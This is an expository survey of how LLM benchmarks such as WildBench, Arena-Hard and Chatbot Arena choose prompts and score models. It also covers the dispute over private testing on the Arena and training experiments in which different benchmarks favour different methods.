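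WildBench's minimum length excludes very short requests. "Heating broken 2 weeks landlord ignoring me what do i say" would barely meet it, but "landlord wont fix heating" would not. The average WildBench query has 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval. Unlike Arena-Hard, WildBench can test some follow-up requests, because it keeps up to four earlier turns of a conversation.

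Removing duplicates discards information about how common each request is. If 300 tenants send nearly identical requests, the test keeps only one. Lin and colleagues later restored the proportions of broad task types, such as editing and planning, but not the frequencies within each type. WildBench also keeps one conversation per device, which brings it closer to counting users instead of messages.

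WildBench and Arena-Hard differ most in how they filter for difficulty. WildBench keeps a task if at least one of the three models rates it above "easy". For Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A request for a program that counts the faces in a video has all seven qualities, a question about who was US president in 1975 has four, and "Yo, what up my brother" has none. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, 17.9% had six or more. A request for a letter to a landlord calls for some legal knowledge and has a real use, but it would probably have fewer than six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their list may favour technical subjects.

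Arena-Hard then takes the same number of prompts from every topic it selects, however popular the topic is. Lin and colleagues count over 57% of the resulting test as coding and debugging. By comparison, technical help made up 13.5% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024, soon after both tests appeared. WildBench has a more even mix, while more than half of AlpacaEval is requests for information.

The last step is to score each model by comparing its answers with those of other models. For each WildBench item, two language models wrote a checklist of five to ten questions, which people reviewed. For a request for a "beautiful and poetic" essay on the G20 summit, the checklist covers style, length and references to ancient Indian history. GPT-4-Turbo uses the checklist to compare the tested model's answer with one from each of three baseline models. A much better answer gets 1 point, a slightly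 better one 0.5, a tie 0, a slightly worse one -0.5 and a much worse one -1. A slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer. Arena-Hard compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, in both orders, and costs about $20 per tested model.

WildBench and AlpacaEval disagree about two versions of Llama 3. One is a model with 8 billion parameters that had an extra round of preference training called SimPO, and the other is Meta's own model with 70 billion. On AlpacaEval the small model won, with a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench it lost in every group of tasks:

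| WildBench tasks | 8B with SimPO | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information or advice | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| Creative tasks | 50.6 | 54.3 |
| Coding | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| Mathematics and data | 24.0 | 42.1 |
| Reasoning and planning | 40.9 | 50.1 |

AlpacaEval has few coding and mathematics items, which helps the small model. But no reweighting of these five groups would put the small model first, so the task mix can't fully explain the reversal. AlpacaEval's easier prompts and different judging instructions probably account for some of it.

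### Why designers prefer hard prompts

Li and colleagues compared hard prompts with random ones from the same source. For each set, they counted the pairs of models it separated (those whose confidence intervals didn't overlap) and measured how closely its ranking matched Chatbot Arena's.

| Prompts | Pairs separated | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 80.5% | 0.95 |
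| Random Chatbot Arena prompts, two samples | 74.7% and 76.3% | 0.65 and 0.73 |
| Hard WildChat prompts | 86.7% | 0.92 |
| Random WildChat prompts | 75.6% | 0.46 |

The random prompts separated nearly as many pairs, but often ranked the models differently than voters did. This is odd, because a random sample of Chatbot Arena's prompts should resemble what its visitors vote on more closely than a sample of hard prompts. Chance is unlikely to be the main reason, since the random samples ranked most pairs with confidence. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is a more likely cause. When two answers to an easy question are about equally good, it may choose by length or layout, and the same preference then affects every such prompt. If so, the difficulty filter partly makes up for a weak judge, and random prompts would work better with a stronger one.

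A test of hard prompts can also lead to choosing the wrong model for ordinary use. Suppose hard prompts are 18% of requests, and model A beats model B by 5 points on those but trails by 2 on the rest. A wins the hard test but trails by about 0.7 points over all requests (0.82 × 2 − 0.18 × 5).

The headline agreement figures for these tests also mostly concern hard prompts. WildBench's pairwise score correlated at 0.98 with voters' ratings of six leading models on hard English prompts. Arena-Hard's best-known figure, 98.6%, also compares rankings on hard prompts, after adjusting both for style. Without the style adjustment or the restriction to hard prompts, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's English ranking was 0.93.

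### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among its voters, describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that the site has chosen. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that one model is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't directly influence it.

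Models face different opponents, so Arena converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which R is a model's rating:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Kimi K3 22nd with 1,488 for the week ending 22 November 2026. The 39-point gap gives Gemini a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. Leaving ties aside, a visitor who compared the two on one prompt would prefer the 22nd-ranked model's answer about 44% of the time.

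Small gaps between models' scores may be due to chance alone. Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

The formula assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will beat C, even if C is good at exactly what A is bad at. The rating is an average over the prompts visitors send, so like any average, it depends on the mix of tasks.

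### Who votes, and on what

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a platform with 240,000 votes and found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes in total and over 10 million users a month. Anyone can take part, and the ratings don't correct for how voters differ from the general population.

Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so they know what each prompt was for, whereas OpenAI's labelers in 2022 had to guess what a customer wanted. But visitors usually vote before they have used the answer, so their votes can't show which answer works better in practice, such as which of two letters gets the heating repaired.

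Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that about a third of prompts qualified as "hard" in November 2025, and that 5.5% met a stricter "expert" standard. Arena also ranks models separately on hard prompts, on expert prompts and in eight occupational fields, including law and medicine. A company that wants a model for legal work can check the ranking for law as well as the overall rating.

Visitors may also reward presentation. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced "style control". It adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues, who use the same idea for Arena-Hard, write it as

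P(A wins) = logistic[β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

Here β is a model's strength apart from style, each z is the proportional difference between the two answers in one feature, and γ is that feature's influence on the vote. For length, z is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B) before rescaling, so answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02.

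In a test of style control on Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-70B was told to explain everything in as much detail as possible. Its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but fell from 41.7 to 39.8 with it. Of the four style features that the correction controls for, length had the most influence.

Style control estimates which answer people would have preferred if both had looked alike, rather than which one they did prefer. This is useful for comparing content but less suitable for predicting satisfaction, since someone following a recipe may want a numbered list. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search models, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

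### The dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena favoured a few large developers. They examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Chatbot Arena. Developers could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see the scores and publish only the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Even if all the versions were equally good, the highest of 27 noisy scores would probably be too high.

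To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the best score exploits this noise.

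The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive.

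The estimates vary because the gain from picking the best score depends on the standard error, which falls as votes increase. By a rough calculation, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will exceed their true rating by about two standard errors on average. Each of Cohere's two scores had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 such scores would be about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5. Even 11 points would have lifted the seventh model in the November 2026 ranking to third.

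If the versions really differ, a developer who picks the highest scorer also tends to get a model that voters like more. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That argument holds only to the extent that Chatbot Arena's votes represent what the model's eventual users need.

Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies received more of the conversations, which they could use for training. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data. LMArena replied that it shows leading models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that open models had 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the critics. Much of the difference between these figures comes from which models are counted as open. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with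 public weights, or 38.6% in total.

They then raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a model judge, rather than visitors, scores Arena-Hard. The result therefore doesn't show how far the model would have risen in the public ranking, but it is good evidence that a developer can train for this kind of prompt without improving much elsewhere.

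Finally, they found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry ratings depend on chains of comparisons that link every model to the others, so an old model's rating becomes less reliable as its links disappear. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Llama 4 Maverick had already shown how a high rating could mislead the public. The votes were real, but Meta had entered a version that people couldn't download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version, which ranked far lower.

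### What has changed since

Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several unnamed versions of a model and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published and a limit of about three versions at a time. But a model that Arena tested before release now carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the advantage from a lucky score. A developer who wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. These rules would have prevented a repeat of the Maverick case if the developer admitted that the two models differed, but they rely on developers to tell the truth.

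The prompts behind Arena's ratings have also changed. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from people who came to chat with one model and had part of their conversation turned into a comparison. These prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added corrections for both. A change in the mix of prompts can now change a model's rating.

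Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a ranking added in July 2026 for factual accuracy, which voters often can't check. That month, Arena also introduced AutoEval, which replaces votes on a new model with a reward model's predictions. As Arena explains, the reward model was trained on visitors' past votes, so AutoEval aims to measure the same thing as the votes and may miss later changes in what visitors want.

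Arena's ranking of agents, which began in June 2026, uses signals from users' behaviour, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. These signals reflect actual use more closely than votes do, but they need careful interpretation. One score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

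Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. Selling evaluations to companies whose models it ranks would give Arena a reason to keep them happy, so it matters more that outsiders can check the ratings. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data.

### Choosing the people or the work

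A designer can decide whom or what a test should represent before collecting any data. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose the people first, recruiting 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples that matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States on several characteristics. Participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models, rated the answers and filled in surveys about themselves. Together, the ratings and surveys show whose preferences a model satisfies. But the researchers asked for some conversations about values and controversial subjects, so the prompts don't show how often people make everyday requests, such as for help with a letter.

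HUMAINE (2025) is a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. In it, 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. Prolific reweighted the groups to match census figures, much as an evaluator can reweight types of task.

Age divided the participants more than any other characteristic Prolific examined, and a model's rank could change considerably between age groups. A site whose visitors are mostly young could therefore produce a ranking that is wrong for older users, however many votes it collects. People who are paid to have a conversation may also have no real problem to solve, which weighting can't correct. A participant who invents a dispute with a landlord has less reason to read the answer closely than someone who is really in one.

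For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations by total pay and had experienced professionals write tasks based on their own jobs, each with a finished piece of work such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared the model's version with the human one without knowing which was which. The full test has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, so film editors have the same weight as software developers despite the difference in total pay.

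GDPval also gives the model the instructions and files at the start, but much of a professional's work is finding out what a client wants. A lawyer who receives the tenant's message would first ask about the lease.

| Test | Target it represents | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Harder English requests to a free research chatbot | Easy requests and other languages |
| Arena-Hard | Demanding, mostly technical requests from Chatbot Arena | Most everyday writing and advice |
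| Arena | Visitors' preferences on prompts they choose | People who don't visit, and what happens after the vote |
| PRISM | Views of people recruited in many countries | The usual mix of tasks |
| HUMAINE | Preferences of the US and UK populations | Other countries, and requests that arise from real need |
| GDPval | Clearly specified digital work in 44 occupations | Personal requests and unpaid work |

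## Training experiments scored on more than one benchmark

In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one base model in different ways and score every copy on the same tests. This removes most of the differences in size, data and developer that prevent leaderboards from showing what a particular training method did. If different copies score highest on different tests, a developer's choice of training method depends on which test they use.

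### Choosing the training examples

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 example tasks and had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more instructions, with inputs and answers, as a cheap source of training data. One of them reviewed 200 examples and found that only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer. They trained the 175B GPT-3 on this data, and trained other copies on 50,000 examples each from Super-NaturalInstructions and the T0 collection.

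The copy trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5 on ROUGE-L on that collection's test tasks, against 39.9 for the Self-Instruct copy. The researchers also wrote 252 instructions based on everyday uses such as email and social media, and rated the answers themselves. The Self-Instruct copy did much better on these. Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions levelled off after training on a few hundred generated instructions, but ratings on the user-style instructions kept rising until about 16,000. The raters had a stake in the method, which weakens the result, but the reversal in ranking fits OpenAI's finding with FLAN and T0.

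In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) ran a much wider comparison, training Meta's LLaMA 13B on each of 12 instruction datasets and on mixtures of them. The AlpacaEval column gives the win rate against an OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training data | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM (school mathematics) | Codex-Eval (coding) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
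| FLAN V2 (NLP datasets) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca (GPT-4's answers) | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT (shared conversations) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No single dataset produced the best model on every test. A developer choosing by MMLU would pick FLAN V2, which leads ShareGPT by 1.3 points, but the resulting model loses almost every comparison on AlpacaEval. A developer choosing by AlpacaEval would give up little on MMLU but 13.5 points on school mathematics, compared with the mixture.

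The AlpacaEval win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Answers in the ShareGPT training data average 358 tokens, compared with 31 in FLAN V2. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was judging answers by length alone, and some tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, do need more than 31 tokens. But GPT-4 gave a 7B model trained on the seven-dataset mixture a higher win rate than a 65B model trained only on human-written data, while the 65B model did better when 18 expert annotators marked whether each answer was acceptable on its own.

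Even tests that share prompts can produce different results. AlpacaEval includes the 252 instructions from the Self-Instruct experiment, yet on AlpacaEval LLaMA 13B won only 5.0% of comparisons after training on the Self-Instruct data and 4.2% after training on Super-NaturalInstructions. The base model and judge differed between the two tests, but the opponent probably matters too. When two weak models both lose almost every comparison with a strong one, it is hard to tell from their win rates which is better.

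### Style and knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested a popular shortcut of the time, training a small open model on ChatGPT's answers. Their base models were GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The table shows the models' accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, where ChatGPT scored 31.

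| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model with the most imitation training. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

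The fall on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of knowledge, because an answer that gives the correct name in a full sentence scores zero under exact match. Training on short factual answers would discourage full sentences, which could explain part of the gain in the last row. But the broad conversations didn't improve MMLU or coding scores either, so the central finding doesn't depend on Natural Questions.

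In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported the most optimistic result for small datasets. They made the LIMA model by training LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, then compared it with other assistants on 300 prompts. People preferred its answers to those of a copy of LLaMA 65B trained on 52,000 examples, and found them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its first round of training, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use.

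Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, tested whether LIMA's approach also worked on older benchmarks. They trained each of two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, separately on the LIMA examples and on larger "Instruct" datasets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, which contain many traditional NLP tasks. The Instruct models did better on a suite of 34 benchmarks. But when GPT-4 was used to compare answers to LIMA's 300 prompts, the LIMA models did better, by 54.7% to 45.3% for MPT-7B and 60.7% to 39.3% for MPT-30B.

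They also trained MPT-30B on a random 1,000 of the Instruct examples. This model matched the one trained on all 56,200 on the benchmark suite, but GPT-4 preferred its answers to LIMA's only 20.5% of the time, roughly half the rate for the full dataset. The conclusion about how much data to use therefore depended on the test, as it had for Self-Instruct.

Jha and colleagues avoided the conflict by combining the LIMA examples with at most a few thousand Instruct examples. The resulting models came close to the full Instruct models on the benchmarks, and GPT-4 rated the smaller model above its LIMA counterpart 65.1% of the time.

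### Preference training

Length may account for much of what a judge rewards in preference training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm most often used for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. They sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands, then averaged the rise in reward within the bands. They divided this average by the total rise in reward to get the share of the gain that longer answers don't explain.

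They also replaced the reward model with a rule that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a 117-token answer gets a score of 0.75 regardless of its content. A simulated judge then compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model that training started from.

| Training data | Gain not explained by length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length rule | Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers |
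|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 2.0% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 53.4% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 27.2% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length rule, which ignores content, did about as well as a reward learned from preferences. Length alone does not explain this result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers (last column) helped much less on two of the datasets, even though those answers were longer on average than the ones from the length rule. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model stopped the model from padding its answers with repetition and so pushed it towards more descriptive ones. A win rate of 58% therefore shows that the judge rated the answers as better, but not that the reward model had learned what a good answer is.

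In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train copies of the openly released Tülu 2 13B on 14 preference datasets, then scored them on 11 benchmarks. Training on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Testing only instruction following would not have revealed the drop in safety. None of the datasets changed the factual knowledge score by more than about a point.

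In a comparison on five datasets, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, scoring 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Most of the truthfulness deficit came from one dataset, Nectar, where PPO trailed by 8 points, while on UltraFeedback, the best dataset overall, PPO led by 2.2. The five-dataset average is therefore a poor basis for concluding that PPO makes models less truthful.

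No reward model used for PPO was best on every measure either. RewardBench tests the reward models directly, and the other columns show how well the language model did after training with each one.

| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback data | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
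| 70B, UltraFeedback data | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst language model by overall average.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, with SOS-Bench, a set of 19 tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following that all have known right answers. In experiments mainly on trained versions of Llama-3-8B, the judge's preferences did not correlate with any of the three measures. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a large effect on SOS-Bench scores, especially the amount and variety of its data, whereas the gains reported for new preference-training methods had mostly been on judged tests.

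In a test of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, changing one important fact in each of the top-scoring model's answers cut its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. Current judges may well be stricter about facts. SOS-Bench's measure of "substance" also leaves a lot out. It treats knowledge as a measure of honesty, though a model can know the truth and not tell it, and it doesn't measure whether a letter is any good.

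### Training on rewards that a program can check

Since 2025, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics and code. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects ordinary conversation by varying the prompts and the reward separately. Copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base were each trained on 5,000 prompts, all with the same algorithm. The reward came either from a checker, which gave a point for a correct final answer, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without being given a correct answer.

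| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
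| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The five methods score nearly the same on MATH500, but on AlpacaEval the best scores twice as high as the worst. A developer who tested only mathematics and code would have had no reason to prefer chat prompts, and would have missed most of the possible gain in conversation.

The difference persisted when Yin and colleagues changed the scoring. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 but remained well outside the margin of error. The difference also remained after a correction for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, and when the experiment was repeated with an 8B model. But no people rated the answers, and a reward model and a model judge may share biases that these checks don't remove.

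Checkable rewards did not harm conversation in this experiment, since even the mathematics-trained model improved greatly on the untrained one. But when the researchers trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Training it further on questions from many fields instead hardly changed the score (60.4). Pyatkin and colleagues also started with a capable assistant in their experiment with IFEval-style constraints, where AlpacaEval fell by more than a third. Checkable rewards seem to help a raw model converse but can erode the skill in a model that already has it, particularly if the new prompts are narrow.

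Even the two conversation tests gave conflicting results after that further training on mathematics, with Arena-Hard rising slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. More than half of Arena-Hard is coding and debugging, so its score could easily fail to show a decline in everyday answers.

*VerIF* (2025) reports no conflict after reinforcement learning with automatic verification of whether answers follow instructions. Training used only single-turn English prompts, but the model also improved at following instructions in other languages and in longer conversations. Its mathematics and language understanding did not get worse. However, tests of mathematics would not have detected the loss in general answer quality that Pyatkin and colleagues found.

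Writing is the hardest case because no program can check it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimised without a reliable checker tend to write fluent but low-quality text. *Writing-Zero* (2025) substitutes a trained judge, which scores each of two pieces of writing from 0 to 10, and uses the scores as rewards. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) instead checks an answer for elements of content and style taken from a reference answer. Its experiment includes a control model trained on random rewards. If that model improved as much as the others, the checks could not be the reason for the gain.

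### Variety of answers

Most benchmarks collect one answer per prompt, so they can't detect when a model has started giving everyone the same answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) treats this sameness as a drawback of alignment training. Some methods estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking whether they disagree, and these methods fail if the answers always agree. Testing whether training designed to preserve variety reduces the problem would best establish the cause, but the paper leaves this to future work.

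Variety also matters when a user or a program can try several times and keep the best result. Suppose a trained model always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 20% chance per attempt on 80% of tasks. With k attempts, the base model solves a share of

0.8 × (1 − 0.8^k)

The trained model leads by 60% to 16% with one attempt. With 16 attempts, the base model leads by 78% to 60%.

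*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) looks for this pattern in 14 pairs of base and trained models, with 128 attempts at each task on three agent benchmarks. Training reduced how much models gained from extra attempts, and for almost every pair this reduction grew with the number of attempts. The clearest exceptions were three models whose training had fixed the format of their requests to software tools. But on hard mathematics problems, Yin and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 32.

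### The size of the alignment tax

The most explicit recent definition of the alignment tax is in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026):

tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

Φ is the score, θ_pre is the model before alignment training, θ_safe is the model after it, and D is the set of tests. The tax depends on D, so a model has a separate alignment tax for each test. By this formula, GPT-3's alignment tax from RLHF in 2022 was 20.6 points on SQuAD and −14.1 points on RTE, where a negative tax is a gain.

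*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measures the alignment tax unusually carefully, by repeating a form of DPO training with eight random seeds. On average, scores fell by 30.16 on a routing task and by 3.52 on producing JSON, a structured data format. The average change on extracting information was −0.55, too small to distinguish from zero. Averaging the three results gives about −11, which is not close to any of them. It was also hard to predict which skills would suffer. Extraction did not measurably change, although the preference data had no examples of it, while JSON production got worse despite 171 related examples.

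Alignment training can also lower scores on one part of a benchmark while raising the average. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports MT-Bench scores for a Qwen2-7B model with an adjustable strength of alignment. At the highest setting, the average rose, with the score for the first question in each conversation going from 7.60 to 8.51, but the score for the follow-up fell from 7.20 to 7.06. With only 80 conversations, the fall of 0.14 could be due to chance.

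### Task mix, judge bias or noise

When two benchmarks favour different training methods, the main possible explanations are that the methods are good at different tasks, the scoring is biased, or the difference is due to chance. An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a new winner suggests |
|---|---|---|
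| Prompts | Trained models and scoring method | Task mix |
| Scoring method | Trained models, prompts and answers | Biased judge or metric |
| Random seed for training | Training method, prompts and scoring method | Noise |

Some of the experiments changed the prompts or the judge. When Jha and colleagues replaced LIMA's prompts with Instruct prompts, GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA model. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums, the ranking hardly changed. In both cases the prompts alone can't explain the reversal, so the scoring is the more likely cause. By contrast, the winner in Yin and colleagues' experiment stayed the same under a second judge, so a quirk of the first judge can't explain the result.

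If changing the scoring method produces a new winner, the evaluator still has to find out which method is wrong. An easy way to do this is to plant errors. An evaluator could take a good letter to a landlord, change only the legal deadline for repairs to a wrong one, and see whether the judge's score falls. Closed tests need checking too. People could re-mark the imitation models' Natural Questions answers and accept correct ones written in full sentences. If the loss disappeared, the models had changed their style rather than forgotten facts.

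Noise has two sources. One is the limited number of prompts. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly six points, so GPT-4's 54.7% preference for the smaller LIMA model could be chance, although Jha and colleagues averaged three sets of answers, which helps a little. The other is training itself, because two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each method has n runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

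s × √(2/n)

If s is 1.5 points and each method is run once, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one method is better. A researcher would need about 35 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point lead at the usual 5% significance level. Few can afford this for a large model, and Jha and colleagues say that computing costs kept them from repeating their training even once. Even eight runs leave some doubt about small differences. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, routing was the worst task in all eight runs, but extraction lost less than JSON in only six.

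### What a comparison of methods should report

A paper that compares alignment methods should state the base model and what training it had already had, since the same reward can help a model that has only been pretrained and harm one already trained as an assistant. It should also state how closely the training examples resemble each test. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions data gives the best scores on Super-NaturalInstructions, but those scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles other requests.

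A paper should report results separately for each task type, including at least one closed test and one set of open-ended prompts that none of the methods trained on. For the open-ended prompts, it should also report answer lengths, verdicts from a second judge from another developer, and grades from qualified people on a sample. If users will make several attempts, it should report success rates for more than one number of attempts.

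A paper on such an experiment should give the spread between training runs, or say that there was only one. It should also explain how the researchers chose which saved version of each model to test. LIMA picked its version by hand using 50 development prompts, and OpenAI picked the FLAN and T0 versions with its reward model. Both methods are reasonable, but the first favours models that do well on similar prompts, and the second favours models that do well with similar judges. The researchers should also release the models' answers, so that others can grade them again with a better judge without repeating the training.

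## Whether scores on different benchmarks agree across models

Copies of one model trained in different ways often rank differently on different benchmarks. But among the models that developers release, scores on different benchmarks are mostly correlated, so a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding too. If this pattern extends to open-ended requests, a benchmark with an unrepresentative mix of tasks could still identify the best model, which is the strongest argument that the mix matters little.

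### Two numbers per model

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks from release posts, technical reports and leaderboards. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) had a score.

They found that the table is approximately "rank 2", meaning that two numbers per model are nearly enough to reproduce all of its scores:

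score ≈ a + u × g + v × h

Each model has two numbers, g and h, that stay the same across benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own average score, a, and two weights, u and v, for how much its scores depend on g and h. If a benchmark has an average of 60 and weights of 10 and −4, a model with g = 1.5 and h = 0.5 should score about 60 + 15 − 2, or 73.

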